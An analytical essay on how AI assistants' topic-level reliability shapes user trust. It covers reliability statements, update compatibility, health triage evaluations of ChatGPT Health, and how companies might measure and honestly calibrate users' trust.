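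Preparation made a disappointing assistant more acceptable to people but didn't affect how accurately or quickly they did the task. That is good if they would otherwise give up an assistant that helps them, but bad if the assistant isn't worth using.

### Stating reliability by topic

A company could also tell users how reliable the assistant is on each topic. A single figure, such as 89% for recipes and tax combined, would hide the difference between the two. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how ordinary users want AI explained, a few participants objected to overall figures for a similar reason. One, considering a self-driving car, preferred a breakdown by road and weather because it showed "how often I should be confident in rainy days".

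Cabrera et al. (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested something close to a topic-level reliability statement by telling participants about groups of cases in which an AI aid tended to fail. Participants made more accurate decisions in two of the three tasks, but not in classifying satellite images. Part of the gain came from people overruling the AI where they knew it was weak, though this varied a good deal. The rest came from people relying on it more in cases without a warning. Cabrera et al. suggest that isolating the errors made the AI look more dependable elsewhere.

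A warning about the assistant's tax answers could therefore protect users' trust in its recipes. But it would do harm if the company had overlooked another weak topic, because users might assume the assistant was good at any topic without a warning.

The warning also has to tell people what to do. In the review-judging task, participants sometimes knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to overrule it. "Tax answers are 60% reliable" leaves a user in the same position. "Check any limit or deadline against this year's form" is easier to act on.

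Accuracy figures can also backfire. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes an earlier study in which stating an AI's accuracy made people rely on it more, even when the stated accuracy was 50% on a choice between two options, no better than chance. Perhaps people take any number as a sign that somebody has tested the system.

General disclaimers don't seem to be an adequate substitute. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), moving a disclaimer made no statistically significant difference to how much participants felt it influenced them. Participants also trusted medical text more than financial text, with average ratings of 4.15 and 3.85. Users may therefore trust an assistant more on one subject than another, even when the disclaimer is the same.

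A good topic-level statement about reliability would reduce use, and some of that reduction would be right. Suppose a wrong tax answer does 0.5 units of harm when the user is only curious and 1.5 when she is about to file her return, and each case accounts for half the questions. The first 100 questions are worth 60 − 20 = 40 and the second 100 are worth 60 − 60 = 0. If the statement persuades everyone in the second group to go elsewhere, tax is still worth 40 a month, but users see 40 failures instead of 80. Tax use would fall by half, and nobody would be worse off.

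### Updates that break what users have learned

A company can also improve the assistant on its weak topic, but an update that raises average accuracy can still make users worse off. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it about elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she acts on wrong predictions she has no reason to doubt.

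They tested the idea in a game about spotting defective objects. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object and was right 80% of the time. Players could accept the recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the answer worked out for no gain or loss. Always accepting would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so players could profit only by learning where Marvin failed. For instance, Marvin might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else.

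Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players got a version of Marvin that was 85% accurate. If the update only removed errors, so that Marvin now failed only on small blue squares, players did better than with no update. If the update introduced new errors, they did worse than with the old, less accurate version, because they had to relearn where Marvin failed.

A player who has learned Marvin's weak spot accepts the other 80% of recommendations and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the new version fixes the weak spot but errs on 15% of objects, all among those she accepts. Until she notices, her average falls to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object.

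Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as

(cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

An update with no new errors scores 1, and the extreme example above scores 0.65 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.81. When the researchers used ordinary training to retrain simple models on 5,000 examples instead of 200, the new versions predicted better but scored even lower, between 0.40 and 0.76. The lowest score was for a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Its new version got 60% of the cases the old version had got right wrong.

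Their remedy is to add a penalty during training for errors that the old version didn't make. A larger penalty increases compatibility and eventually reduces accuracy, but the first gains in compatibility reduce accuracy only slightly. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring the penalty to individual users, and the benefits varied widely between them. These studies used small models that sorted cases into categories. A language model's answers are harder to score as right or wrong, so a company would have to apply the same test to a fixed set of questions for each topic.

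Compatibility matters even more after users have dropped a topic. Suppose users have cut their tax questions from 200 a month to 50. An update then raises accuracy on tax from 60% to 90% and lowers it on recipes from 95% to 93%. On a test with the original mix of questions, average accuracy rises from 89% to 92.5%. But on the questions people now ask, the update gains 30 in value on tax and loses 40 on recipes, a net loss of 10.

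The update would be worthwhile if people came back and asked at least 13 more tax questions a month, but first they have to know about it. Announcing that "deduction limits now come from this year's official tables" addresses the fault the tax user saw, and she can easily check it. A general claim that the assistant is better than ever gives her little reason to try again. The company should be sure the fix works before announcing it, because a second disappointment after an explicit invitation may be harder to repair than the first.

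### Health advice in ChatGPT

Deployment choices are difficult for health advice because the same assistant is very good at some health questions and very bad at others. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a dedicated part of ChatGPT that kept health conversations separate and gave private data extra protection. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Health to answer users' medical questions* (2026), the main chat would detect medical questions and suggest switching to it.

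*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the new service on 60 descriptions of patients. Each description had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each version. The table covers the cases with a single correct answer.

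| Correct advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 48% |

Errors at the two ends of the scale differ greatly in how much harm they can do. Most people who could have stayed at home were told to book an appointment, a small failure that wastes time. In more than half the emergencies, the advice was to wait a day or two, which can be fatal. The company also bears some of the risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* describes a Florida lawsuit alleging that advice from an earlier version of ChatGPT delayed treatment for a blood clot in the lung.

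OpenAI could not just withhold advice on emergencies, because ChatGPT Health would first have to recognise them, which it was failing to do. The 48% is also based on only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, which were the only emergencies in the table. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 tests with strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, it never underestimated the urgency.

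A user has no practical way to learn this pattern. Ramaswamy and colleagues give the example of a banner offering a crisis line. It appeared in all 16 versions when a patient described thoughts of taking an overdose, but in none when the description also included normal laboratory results. They write that when reliability is inconsistent, "users cannot learn when to rely on the system".

Even the reliability figure is hard to measure. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 descriptions to six other models. On the four emergency descriptions, the models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time with the original wording, which required a single-letter answer, and 50% of the time when they replied in ordinary prose to a message written as a patient might write it. But all the prose answers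 counted as underestimates recommended being seen the same day, which the scoring treated as less than an emergency. Many answers also asked the patient to check something first, and a single-message test can't score what happens next.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not retest ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show that it is reliable. They do show that a company could publish very different figures for the same topic by changing the form of the test. A statement about an assistant's reliability on a topic should therefore describe the test questions used, and those questions should resemble what users type.

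OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, among people with access to the separate space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. Health questions came up during other tasks, such as when somebody with a food allergy asked for a recipe. In July, OpenAI began letting users draw on their health information anywhere in ChatGPT. For the tax user's assistant, this suggests that a separate "tax mode" would miss many tax questions, such as one that comes up while she is building a spreadsheet.

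A specialised tool isn't always more accurate. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, a British health service. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies, while the symptom checker sent one of them, an acute eye condition, to a call with a nurse. The checker handled every non-emergency correctly, while both chatbots treated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was. There were too few cases to establish which is better overall, but the checker's one error at least led to a nurse who could correct it.

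Users' opinions of an assistant's health advice can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health answers with at least one possible factual error, as flagged by automatic monitors, fell by 71% in two months. Physicians also rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free users, above answers written by other physicians. The announcement doesn't give the error rates before and after the fall, which could have been 10% and 3%, or 1% and 0.3%. Somebody who gave up on ChatGPT's health advice in March still has good reason to test it again, but she would need the actual rate to decide how much to rely on it.

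### Why more trust is the wrong target

A serious objection to all of this is that a company trying to prevent lost trust will often find it cheaper to make its assistant's errors harder to see than to make the assistant more reliable.

Suppose each tax failure a user notices leads them to make one fewer recipe request a month. If users notice half of the 80 failures, the company loses 40 recipe requests, worth 36. If smoother writing cuts the share they notice to 10%, it loses 8, worth about 7. The company's figures improve by about 29, although the assistant gives as many wrong answers as before. Users now miss 32 more of those wrong answers and may act on them.

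A team can end up favouring styles of answer that hide errors without intending to. If it tests several styles and keeps whichever brings the most users back, it will favour the ones that hide errors if those keep people asking. Setting users' expectations carries a similar risk, since Kocielnik and colleagues used it to make people more willing to accept an assistant that was wrong half the time.

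The company should aim for users' trust to match the assistant's reliability on each topic. It has good reason to win users back on topics where they trust the assistant too little. Where they trust it too much, the company should want them to rely on it less and should count some lost use as a success. This may cost the company money, particularly if its rivals are less frank, so good intentions may not be enough to keep it to this aim.

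### What to measure

A company needs to know how reliable the assistant is on each topic before it can interpret users' behavior. Experts could grade a random sample of real answers every month. With 100 graded tax answers and a reliability of 60%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the assistant's reliability on tax from its reliability on recipes, but too large to detect a small improvement.

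The sample should include questions that people used to ask. If half the tax questions are simple and half complicated, as in the earlier example, and everyone with complicated questions gives up, measured reliability will climb from 60% to 90% even though the assistant hasn't changed. Testing it on a fixed set of old questions would show that it hadn't improved.

The next measure is how often users return to a topic after a failed session compared with a successful one. The graders should decide which sessions failed, because users complain only about failures they notice. For tax, the comparison may have to run from one filing season to the next. The table shows how a company might interpret the result, where "reliable" means better value than the user's next-best option.

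| Topic | Users come back after a failure | Users stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Trust is probably about right | Probably disuse |
| Unreliable | Possible overreliance | Probably a sound decision |

A user's return to an assistant is only weak evidence of trust, because conversation records mostly don't show what users believe, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experiments in which a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI but not how much they trusted it. A company could also ask a sample of users how many tax answers out of ten they expect to be right. Honeycutt and colleagues used such estimates of accuracy as an indirect measure of trust. Subtracting the assistant's actual reliability from users' estimate, both as percentages, gives the error in their trust on each topic.

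To find out whether launching tax reduces use of other topics by 4.4%, the company could launch it for a randomly chosen half of its users and compare how much each half uses recipes over the following months. If 80% of users would normally still be asking for recipes after three months, it would need about 2,100 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 4.4%. A service with only 1,000 recipe requests a month has far fewer users than that, so the company would have to decide whether to launch without knowing how much recipe use would fall. A small trial that found no effect would not be good evidence that the launch was safe.
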